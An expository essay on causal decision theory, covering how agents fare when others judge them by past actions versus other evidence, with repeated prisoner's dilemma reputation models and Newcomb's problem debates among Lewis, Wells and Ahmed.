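# Causal decision theory when others judge you by more than your past actions

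## Causal decision theory and what another party can know about you

According to causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers have developed since the 1970s, the rational act is the one with the best expected causal effects. An agent who always chooses this way, called a causal agent, considers what would happen if she did each act open to her. She treats whatever her act cannot influence as fixed, including what other people already think of her.

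Lenders, employers, friends and strangers all treat a person according to what they expect the person to do. Any party that does this is a predictor, and its belief about the agent's coming choice is the estimate. Sometimes a predictor has only the agent's past conduct to go on, but often it has other evidence too, such as a face, a rumour, long acquaintance or, in the more unusual thought experiments, a scan of the agent's brain. Because of how causal decision theory computes expected utility, an agent that follows it can do well when only past conduct counts and badly when other evidence also counts.

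### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much an agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz's *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without study at 5, passing after study at 1, failing without study at −2 and failing after study at −8. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. So she should study. Because her choice affects whether she passes, it would be a mistake to skip studying on the grounds that she is better off with a free evening whether she passes or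 fails.

The words "if she studies" hide an ambiguity, and the theories divide over it. David Lewis set out his version of the causal reading in *Causal decision theory* (1981):

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · u(a, K)

Here a is an act, P(K) is the agent's probability for K, and u(a, K) is the utility of doing a if K is true. Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that this is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend, or don't depend, on what she does now. The student has roughly three to consider: she will pass whatever she does, she will fail whatever she does, or she will pass only if she studies. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 fit the opinions she already holds. Studying then comes to 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.6,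 as before. P(K) is not conditional on the act, so the agent applies the same weights to every option.

Other causal theorists write the rule differently. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, used counterfactuals of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen", as Robert Stalnaker had suggested to Lewis in a 1972 letter. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues that all the founders' versions rest on such counterfactuals, and proves that they assign acts the same values under certain assumptions about chance. The versions also agree on the cases that matter for reputation.

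Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts a conditional probability where CDT has P(K):

V(a) = Σ_S P(S | a) · u(a, S)

S ranges over possible states of the world, and P(S | a) is the agent's probability for S on the supposition that she in fact does a. The rational act is then the one whose performance would be the best news. The theories agree in the student's case, because studying causes a pass and is therefore also good news about passing. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

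Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, a draft textbook chapter, has an everyday case. A man at a bar is thinking about a third appletini. He believes that people who order a third tend to have addictive personalities, and that people with addictive personalities tend to become smokers, which he badly wants to avoid. His utilities are these:

| | Becomes a smoker | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the drink | −99 | 1 |
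| Stops at two | −100 | 0 |

Suppose he puts his chance of becoming a smoker at 30% if he orders and 10% if he stops. By the evidential formula, ordering scores −99 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = −29 and stopping scores −10, so he should stop. But Titelbaum stipulates that his genes settled his personality long ago and that the drink will not change it. A causal agent therefore uses the same probability, p, for both options. Ordering scores 1 − 100p and stopping scores −100p, so ordering scores higher by 1, the value of the pleasure of drinking, whatever p is.

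Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence". An addictive personality presumably shows up as a craving, and a man who has noticed his craving learns nothing more about his personality by ordering the drink. P(S | a) is then the same for both acts, so EDT also permits him to drink. This defence works for agents with enough insight into themselves. It helps less when someone else is predicting what they will do, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two theories may still recommend different acts if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

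### Newcomb's problem

The most famous watcher of this kind is the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). She knows that a reliable predictor has already guessed her choice, and that it put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing.

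Titelbaum considers an agent who trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time and whose utility equals dollars. For her, one-boxing has an evidential value of 990,000 and two-boxing has 11,000. A causal agent considers two dependency hypotheses: the million is there whatever she takes, or it is absent whatever she takes. If q is her probability that it is there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she takes both boxes. Philosophers have argued for over fifty years about whether she is right to do so.

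Many details of Newcomb's problem are inessential. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the prediction need not even come before the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it. The predictor also need not be very accurate. If r is the value of the thousand as a fraction of the value of the million, CDT and EDT recommend different choices whenever the agent estimates the predictor's average reliability at more than (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. This threshold is low largely because the million is worth so much more than the thousand. If the sure gain were worth half as much as the gain that depends on the prediction, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time, and many judges of character would not be that accurate.

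### What a predictor can go on

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, name some everyday predictors: spouses who judge their partners' faithfulness, employers who judge their employees' trustworthiness, and parents who guess at their children's intentions. These people rely on very different kinds of evidence. The agent's present choice can't change an estimate that a predictor has already made, so these differences matter only for the next estimate, which the choice may or may not influence.

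The agent's record, meaning her observed past actions, is the evidence about her that she has most control over, because whatever she does now becomes part of it. If future lenders will see that she repaid a loan, repaying it causes them to think better of her, and a causal agent counts that benefit like any other.

Gossip is less dependable. Some of it is based on what she did, so a decent act today may become known if somebody sees it and passes it on. Other gossip is false or is really about her brother, and nothing she did caused it.

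Predictors also judge people by how others like them behave. A landlord who has had trouble with students may turn away a student who has never missed a payment, and her paying this month will not change how the earlier tenants behaved. Lewis built his argument on this kind of evidence. In his example, each of two separated prisoners may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by taking the thousand whatever the other does, but both end up poorer if both take it than if neither does. The prisoners are also rough replicas of each other in similar predicaments, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's, though neither choice affects the other. Lewis concluded that each faces a Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner in the predictor's place.

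Faces and voices are harder to classify. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares observes that people form first impressions almost instantly and read one another's posture, cadence of speech and microexpressions (brief, mostly involuntary facial movements). They then use these impressions to decide whom to hire or live with. Soares argues that if a person who was going to act differently would have given off different signs, the signs carry information about the later act, even though that act cannot change them. Soares claims that most decisions involving other people have this structure, but grants that in many of them the effect on the payoffs is too small to matter. Soares relies on everyday observation, does not measure how well strangers read each other, and admits that con men often seem trustworthy. People also have some control over the signs they give off. Poker players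 work at hiding theirs, but a player who can do so learned it through earlier practice, and the bet he is about to make does not improve his control.

People who know an agent well have evidence from both his past actions and other signs of what he is like. A friend of ten years has seen a long record of what he does, but she has also noticed what makes him hesitate and how he talks about people who have left the room. From this she forms a view of his dispositions, the lasting tendencies to choose in certain ways, such as keeping promises at a cost, that make up his character. If he lets her down today, she may revise her view for next time, but nothing he does now can change the view that led her to lend him her car last week.

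Direct inspection needs no history at all. To predict whether someone will take the thousand, Lewis suggested, one could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation and watch. The replica might be flesh and blood or a pattern of bits in a computer. Everitt and colleagues add that the predictor of an AI system may have its source code. The agent's act cannot alter a scan or a copy that someone took beforehand, and it will alter the next one only if it changes the agent's own workings. (Functional decision theory, a later rival to CDT, has an agent choose as if setting the output of her decision procedure in such copies too.)

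### The causal diagram

All of this fits on a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's disposition has arrows to her past acts, to visible signs such as her face or the readout of a scan, and to her later act. Her record is some guide to the future because her disposition influences both her past and later acts. The past acts and the visible signs each have an arrow to the estimate. The estimate determines how the predictor treats her, and that treatment and her later act together produce the outcome. No arrow runs from the later act to the estimate.

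The estimate and the later act therefore tend to match because they share a cause. Titelbaum gives Newcomb's problem the same causal structure, in which the state of the agent's brain leads both to the prediction and to the number of boxes she takes. In the bar, the common cause is the addictive personality.

Everitt and colleagues formalize the point with a graph that has a hidden state s, an act a and a result e. The hidden state influences both the act and the result, and the act influences the result, so P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a). An evidential agent who considers an act weights the hidden states by P(s | a), so the act changes her estimate of them. A causal agent treats the act as an intervention, so she deletes the arrow from s to a and weights the hidden states by P(s). When reputations are involved, s includes both the agent's disposition and the predictor's estimate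 based on it. According to *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), orthodox CDT accepts that an act can tell you about things outside your control, but doesn't allow you to count that information when you decide.

Soares describes a job interview with the same causal structure. If the candidate comes in looking confident, he gets the job, worth $100,000, however he behaves afterwards. If he looks shy and is then timid, he gets nothing. If he looks shy and is then bold, the interviewers laugh at him, which costs him the equivalent of $10. Soares stipulates that candidates who are going to be bold look confident and those who are going to be timid look shy. Once the interview has begun, the candidate's demeanour has already determined whether he gets the job, so being timid can't leave him worse off and may save him $10. A causal agent will therefore be timid, and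 because he was going to be timid, he looked shy when he came in and doesn't get the job. Few interviewers read people this well, but $100,000 is so much more than $10 that even a slight tendency for demeanour to match later conduct would leave bold candidates better off on average.

The ordinary word "reputation" covers everything that others believe about an agent, including both what she causes them to believe and what she doesn't. Her record belongs to the part she causes, as does any gossip that reports it accurately. Suppose a customer owes a shopkeeper money and will want credit again next month. If the shopkeeper decides by checking his ledger, paying today adds an entry that will get her the credit, so a customer who follows causal decision theory pays. If he decides by looking at her face, paying today leaves no record that he will consult. What he sees next month will depend on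 her disposition then, and if he reads faces well, he will see that she pays only when the payment will be taken into account.

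## Treatment based on past actions: models of repeated dealings

A customer who pays her debt because the shopkeeper checks his ledger gives up money today for credit next month. Whether this is worth it depends on how much she would save by not paying, how much she would later lose by being refused credit, and how much she cares about the future. Game theorists study such choices with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds.

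### When cooperation pays

In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. In a single round, a causal agent defects because she gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

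Now suppose the game has no fixed end, and she is sure her partner will cooperate until she defects once and will then defect forever. Economists call his strategy "grim trigger". Her discount factor, δ, is what a unit of payoff in the next round is worth to her now. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next round, or both. A player who doesn't mind waiting, but thinks each round has a 10% chance of being the last, has a δ of 0.9.

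If she always cooperates, she gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets T once and P in every later round, because her best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

She gains nothing by planning to defect later instead, because as long as nobody has defected she faces the same comparison in every round.

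*Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007), an introduction to the economic theory, uses a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, which makes the threshold for δ 1/3. An agent with a δ of 0.9 gets 20 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so she cooperates. If her δ is 0.25, cooperating is worth about 2.67 and defecting is still worth 3, so she defects.

A causal agent needs no special rule to reach these answers. She treats her partner's move in the present round as fixed, as she would in a single game, but takes into account that her move now can affect his later ones. The result depends on what she believes about him. If she expects him to defect whatever she does, cooperating leaves her worse off, and two players who expect this of each other will defect forever, however patient they are. Repetition makes cooperation possible for causal agents but doesn't guarantee it, because lasting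 cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

### A known last round

Suppose instead that both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither player's choice can affect how the other treats them later, so both defect. In the ninth, each expects the other to defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so neither gains anything by cooperating, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every earlier one. This argument is called backward induction, and it rules out cooperation in a game of a thousand rounds too.

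Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) observed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that this prediction fits badly with experiments, in which players commonly cooperate for a while and end up better off than the argument implies. The economist Reinhard Selten had found a similar puzzle in a game about a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. The store can either fight each one that enters, at a cost to itself, or accommodate it. By backward induction, the store accommodates every entrant. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, asks what the 101st of 1,000 entrants should think if the store has fought the first hundred, contrary to the prediction each time.

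Backward induction requires a known last round, and each player must also be sure that the other is rational, that the other is sure she is rational, and so on without limit. A causal agent who has doubts about her partner may do well to cooperate. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that always defecting is not a dominant strategy in the repeated game, because it is not the best reply to some suboptimal strategies a partner might follow. The players must also have common knowledge of the exact number of rounds. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from this condition is enough to make cooperation possible again.

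### A small chance of a committed player

Kreps and colleagues kept the last round fixed and relaxed the assumption about rationality. In their game, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector gets a, which is more than 1, and a lone cooperator gets b, which is less than 0. One player, Column, assigns a small probability ε to the other, Row, being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. Otherwise Row is rational and chooses each act for its effect on her total payoff, as a causal agent would.

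Suppose Column has just cooperated. A tit-for-tat player would certainly cooperate now, so if Row defects, Column's probability that she is one drops from ε to zero. Both players then know that she is rational, and by backward induction they defect in every remaining round and earn nothing more. If Row cooperates, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)x)

where x is the probability with which a rational Row would have cooperated. If x is 1, Column has learned nothing and the probability stays at ε. If ε is 0.1 and x is 0.5, it rises to about 0.18. Good conduct therefore improves Row's reputation only when Column thought that a rational player might have behaved badly.

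Row has to compare the two courses. By defecting she gets at most a now and nothing afterwards. To find what she can count on if she cooperates, Kreps and colleagues begin with Column. If he has just cooperated and n rounds remain, he can go on cooperating until Row defects and then defect for good. That earns him n if she is a tit-for-tat player and no worse than b if she is rational, so he expects at least εn + b. A rational Row who copies his moves ends up with nearly as much as he does, and after allowing for the case in which he has just defected, the paper arrives at a minimum for her of ε(n − 1) + 3b − a. If she cooperates now, then, she gets at least b in this round and at least ε(n − 2) + 3b − a from the rest. Together these exceed a whenever

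n > (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε

While more rounds than this remain, a rational Row does exactly what a tit-for-tat player would do, and Column's probability stays where it began.

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 72 rounds, however long the whole game is. Kreps and colleagues also show that nobody defects until 73 or fewer rounds remain, if the players are in an equilibrium and no other equilibrium is better for both of them. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players would cooperate in at least the first 927. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. If Column were certain that Row played tit-for-tat, the same formula would guarantee cooperation only until ten rounds were left, although Column would defect only in the last round.

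In a variant of the model, the players cooperate even though Column knows that Row is rational, because she isn't sure that he knows. She keeps up the imitation in the hope of fooling him, and he acts as if she had succeeded, because he gains from her cooperation too. But not every kind of doubt has this effect. If the only uncertainty is whether one of the players enjoys mutual cooperation, both defect throughout. Similarly, Wolitzky notes that a small chance that the chain store always accommodates entrants changes nothing.

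Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and judged that it appeared to predict behaviour well. Their result supports the model as an account of how people play when they know the game will end, but it is not evidence that people can recognise a cooperator before she has acted.

### Patient players

The 1982 result depends on which committed type the other player considers possible. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier play. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the fixed strategy she would most like to commit to. If her opponents give any positive probability to her being a type that always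 plays it, then in every equilibrium her payoff exceeds a bound. As her discount factor approaches 1, this bound approaches the payoff she would get by committing to that strategy.

Mailath illustrates the theorem with a firm and its customers. The firm chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses a high-priced or a low-priced product. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Customer buys high-priced | Customer buys low-priced |
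|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single sale, the firm makes low effort, and a customer who expects this buys the cheap product. If the sales go on forever and the firm's discount factor is at least 1/2, its average payoff per round in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2. If customers think there is even a slight chance that the firm always makes high effort, a patient firm gets nearly 2 in every equilibrium.

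Wolitzky's short proof shows why. Suppose the firm always makes a high effort. A customer buys the expensive product if he thinks high effort is more likely than low effort. If he doesn't think so, and the firm then makes a high effort, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the firm is of the committed type. That probability can't exceed 1, so starting from 1% it can double only six times, and at most six customers will refuse the expensive product. Starting from one in a million, the limit is nineteen.

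Even if all six refusals come at the start and earn the firm nothing, its average discounted payoff is at least 2δ⁶, or about 1.88 when δ is 0.99. When δ is 0.5, the same bound is about 0.03, which is too low to be useful. The firm needs to be patient because it loses out while building its reputation and benefits afterwards.

A run of hard work leads the customers to expect more of it, whatever the firm's motives. As Wolitzky stresses, this expectation is enough, and they need not also come to believe that the firm is committed to hard work. In both models, others judge the player's character from her actions alone. In Mailath's version, it is an explicit condition that the customers receive no information other than past actions or signals of them. A causal agent can therefore earn the same treatment as a committed player by acting like one for as long as it benefits her. If Column could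 see in the first round which type Row was, a rational Row would gain nothing by imitating the other type, and both would defect from the start.

### A repeated Newcomb problem

Newcomb's problem can be turned into a game of this kind. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with the usual two boxes. In the first round, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. In each later round, it fills the box if she one-boxed in the previous round and leaves it empty if she two-boxed.

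In any round but the last, taking only the opaque box costs her $1,000 now and causes the box to contain an extra $1,000,000 in the next round. A causal agent accepts that exchange, and would do so with any discount factor above 0.001. The formula for the prisoner's dilemma gives the same threshold if T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000 and P is $1,000. In the tenth round, one-boxing gains her nothing, so she takes both boxes.

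Although she knows which round is the last, backward induction gives her no reason to two-box in the earlier rounds. The predictor follows a fixed rule and does not retaliate in advance for the two-boxing it could foresee in round ten. It is in effect playing tit-for-tat, and a rational player whose partner is certain to play tit-for-tat defects only in the last round.

Now replace this predictor with one that scans the agent's brain before each round and fills the box if the scan shows that she is about to one-box. Assume that it is always right and that nothing she does in one round affects what the scan will find in the next. The totals over ten rounds are as follows:

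| Agent's choices | Predictor uses her last choice | Predictor scans her afresh |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes every time | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| One-boxes nine times, then two-boxes | $10,001,000 | $9,001,000 |
| Two-boxes every time | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |

The causal agent gets the best total in the middle column. In the last column, where the predictor scans her, she two-boxes in every round and gets the worst total. By the fifth round she has seen four empty boxes, but she expected them, and they are no evidence that her fifth choice will change what is in the fifth box or the sixth. She would one-box if doing so were habit-forming enough to raise the chance of a favourable scan in the next round by more than a tenth of a percentage point, since that would be worth more than the $1,000 she gives up.

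*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) uses repetition to explain why both answers to the original problem attract people. It starts from Lewis's point that Newcomb's problem can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma. It concludes that an agent should take both boxes if she plays once, and one box if she will play an indefinite number of times. The argument for taking one box requires a predictor that responds to her earlier choices. If the predictor instead scans her afresh each time, a causal agent has no more reason to take one box when playing indefinitely than when playing once.

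### Where the incentive runs out

A causal agent behaves well only as long as doing so has effects she cares about. In the last round of a series whose length is known, good conduct has no such effects, so she defects even against a partner who has treated her well throughout. An uncertain ending can be as damaging if the agent may not survive long enough to become known. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which the players' own actions can end play early. The expected number of rounds may then be smaller than the number in which opponents can fail to respond to good conduct. For example, a restaurant that must close after three bad weeks can't wait for six doubtful customers to be convinced. Without strong assumptions about how exit happens, we can predict little about whether a reputation will form.

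An opponent who chooses before the agent does may also give her no chance to build a record. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem assumes that both sides move at once. They note that it needs modifying when one side moves first, because different strategies can then look the same from outside. For example, if nobody will lend to a borrower, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid.

The less likely others are to see a defection, the weaker the agent's incentive to cooperate. Suppose her partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma notices a defection only with probability m, and never mistakes cooperation for defection. By defecting once, she gains T − R and loses, on average, mδ(R − P)/(1 − δ). If T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and δ = 0.9, the gain is 1 and the average loss is 18m, so she cooperates if the chance of being seen is at least about 5.6%. If she is sure that nobody will ever find out, she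 defects, however patient she is.

Often people see the result of an act but not the act itself. In another of Mailath's examples, diners judge a restaurant only by its meals, which are good more often when the cook has tried hard. A patient restaurant can still expect close to the full payoff of 2, provided its customers think it might be the committed type. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, showed that no such reputation can be permanent unless the conduct behind it would eventually be an equilibrium without the reputation. Once diners trust the restaurant so much that one bad dinner hardly changes their opinion, a causal agent running it does better by occasionally saving effort. These lapses recur until the diners learn what sort of owner they are dealing with. The two results are compatible because the discounted payoff depends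 mostly on the early years, before the diners find out. Wolitzky describes later models in which customers remember only recent conduct. In these models, an owner with a clean recent record repeatedly exploits it, loses the customers' trust and gradually wins it back.

When two people meet only once and neither will tell anyone else about it, the agent's choice cannot affect how others treat her later. For example, a stranger passing through town asks a shopkeeper for a loan. She has no entry in his ledger and will not be back. If he lends to her and she is a causal agent, she keeps the money.

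## Newcomb's problem: an estimate the choice cannot change

The stranger can keep the shopkeeper's money at no cost to herself because he has already lent it. In Newcomb's problem, too, the other party has already acted. The predictor has either put the million in the opaque box or left it out, and in the standard version there is no later round in which the agent's choice could count for or against her. Her possible winnings are as follows:

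| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for taking both boxes

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, and the agent can choose without knowing how likely the million is.

The same reasoning misleads the student who skips studying, because her choice affects whether she passes. Causal decision theorists therefore use the dominance argument only when the act does not influence which column applies, as in Newcomb's problem. Evidential theorists accept the arithmetic too, but they also require that the act give no evidence about which column applies, and in Newcomb's problem it gives very good evidence.

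In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment sets out a related argument that goes back to Nozick. If the agent knew whether the opaque box was full or empty, she would take both boxes either way. So she already knows what a better-informed version of herself would do, and it seems sensible to do the same.

An evidential agent would also take both boxes if she could see inside, because her choice would then tell her nothing new about the contents. She would therefore rather not look. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells, 2019) describes a version in which the agent can look for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If she thinks the predictor is 90% reliable, choosing without looking is worth $900,000 to her and looking first is worth $101,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. A causal agent looks and then takes both boxes.

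### What each choice earns on average

Suppose the predictor is right about a proportion p of one-boxers and the same proportion of two-boxers. One-boxers then win 1,000,000p on average. Two-boxers get the million only when the predictor is wrong, but always get the thousand, so they average 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. One-boxers do better when

1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

This simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, the same threshold above which CDT and EDT disagree.

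| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor is better at recognising one kind of agent than the other, we have to compare how often each kind finds the million. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), puts the break-even point at a difference of 0.001, since the sure thousand is a thousandth of the million. The predictor's overall success rate can be misleading. Suppose nine people in ten are one-boxers and the predictor fills the box for everybody. It is right 90% of the time, but everybody finds the million, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more. Similarly, a lender who trusts everyone in an honest town will seldom be wrong, even if he can't tell an honest borrower from a dishonest one.

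### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis reports that one-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Everyone who accepts the description of the problem agrees that one-boxers end up richer on average, but the two sides disagree about what follows from that.

In one version of the argument, the rational choice is whichever has the highest expected return. Wells objects that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because "expected return" here is just the value that evidential decision theory (EDT) assigns to an act. A better version is an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer than people who follow causal decision theory, and one-boxers argue that the best explanation is that EDT is a better guide to choice.

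Gibbard and Harper instead argued that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards those he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed, and added that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get a million, because the million was not in their boxes when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the irrational choice does not cause the reward. James Joyce gave the same reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this reply the "opportunity defence", because its claim is that the two-boxers who made only a thousand never had an opportunity to make more.

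Lewis did not think this reply should persuade one-boxers. It would be more persuasive if a predictor could enrich people for violating any theory of rationality. So he imagined a predictor that announces it will leave a million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. This story contradicts itself whichever choice that is, and also if EDT is indifferent. If the irrational choice were one-boxing, the million would go to one-boxers, so one-boxing would be good news and EDT would recommend it. The same happens with two-boxing. If EDT were indifferent, the predictor would never leave a million, so two-boxing would be better by $1,000 and EDT would recommend it.

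Some of Lewis's colleagues suggested that even an evidential agent might take both boxes, because she might be so sure of choosing rationally that she expected no million and took both for the thousand. Lewis answered that someone who is still deliberating cannot already be certain what she will do.

An evidential agent can be unlucky, then, but she can't be sure as she chooses that the predictor has reserved the riches for the choice she considers irrational. A causal agent facing Newcomb's problem can be sure of this. One-boxers can count this difference in favour of their theory. Two-boxers can reply that evidential agents avoid this position only because EDT counts an act as rational whenever a reward is likely to accompany it, even if the act does nothing to cause the reward. Lewis called the outcome a standoff.

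### Which agents to compare

Whether the one-boxers' wealth counts against CDT depends on whom we compare. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe how a causal theorist would group the players by what is in the opaque box. Among people who find it empty, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. Among people who find it full, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers have the higher average only because most of them find the box full.

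Schwarz illustrates this with a hypothetical dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

Wells has an example closer to Newcomb's problem, with the same boxes, but the opaque box holds the million if an observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue usually gets $1,000,000 and Green usually gets $1,000. But Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time, and Green could not have done better. If blue-eyed people tended to one-box, one-boxers would be richer on average, but one-boxing would still be a mistake. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor looks for a neural property, E, that one-boxers tend to have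 and two-boxers tend to lack. On this view, E works like blue eyes, and wealth is a guide to rationality only when the agents had equal opportunities.

Wells also looks for a case where opportunities are equal and evidential agents do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or by pointlessly paying $3,000. A predictor has guessed whether she will pay and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expected her to pay the $3,000. In the other two cases, the predictor tossed a coin to set the light. She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

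Suppose an evidential agent who thinks the predictor is always right sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to, and since the light is on, the box must hold the cheque. She is then sure to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it holds the bill, and her expected gain is about $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, she is sure to lose $4,000 if she takes the box for free, but her expected loss is about $3,667 if she pays, so she pays again.

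Before she looks, though, she would rather take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, than pay for it, which is worth −$2,000. She foresees that she would pay for the box after seeing the light, so she pays the $2,000 fee not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent, to whom the coin gave the same chance of a cheque, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

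Ahmed replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argued that Wells had not specified a single decision problem in which the claim is true, and that in each of four ways of specifying one, evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents. He also offered a case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents but end up worse off. Isaacs and Levinstein, who oppose EDT, partly agree with Ahmed. They think the two agents in Wells's case do not face the same problem, because the agents have different beliefs about what they will do later.

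Their own case against EDT has no predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red. Paying makes a red light weaker evidence of tails. In a version where one light is bright and the other dim, it lowers the probability he assigns to torture from 90% to about 87%. EDT therefore tells him to pay, but people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, so in this case the evidential agent is the one who ends up poorer.

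Ahmed also challenges the opportunity defence directly. He starts from examples by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a hidden controller is ready to stop a person from doing something but never has to intervene. In Ahmed's version, Jones can press either of two buttons. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. A chip in his brain is set to detect a pattern that always appears a few seconds before anyone decides to press M. If it does, the controller reprograms the machine so that each button pays an extra $1 million. Jones knows all this. The pattern doesn't appear. He presses O and gets $1,000.

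This is a Newcomb problem in which O corresponds to taking both boxes. Ahmed argues that nobody was preventing Jones from pressing M, but the controller had made it impossible for him to press M without getting the million. If both claims are true, Jones had an opportunity to get the million. The second claim holds only if Frankfurt's controller removes an opportunity even when he does nothing, so anyone who rejects this can keep the opportunity defence. A causal theorist might instead deny the first claim, because Jones's brain lacked the necessary pattern. But if Jones could not have pressed M, he had only one option, so he faced no choice to which a decision theory could apply.

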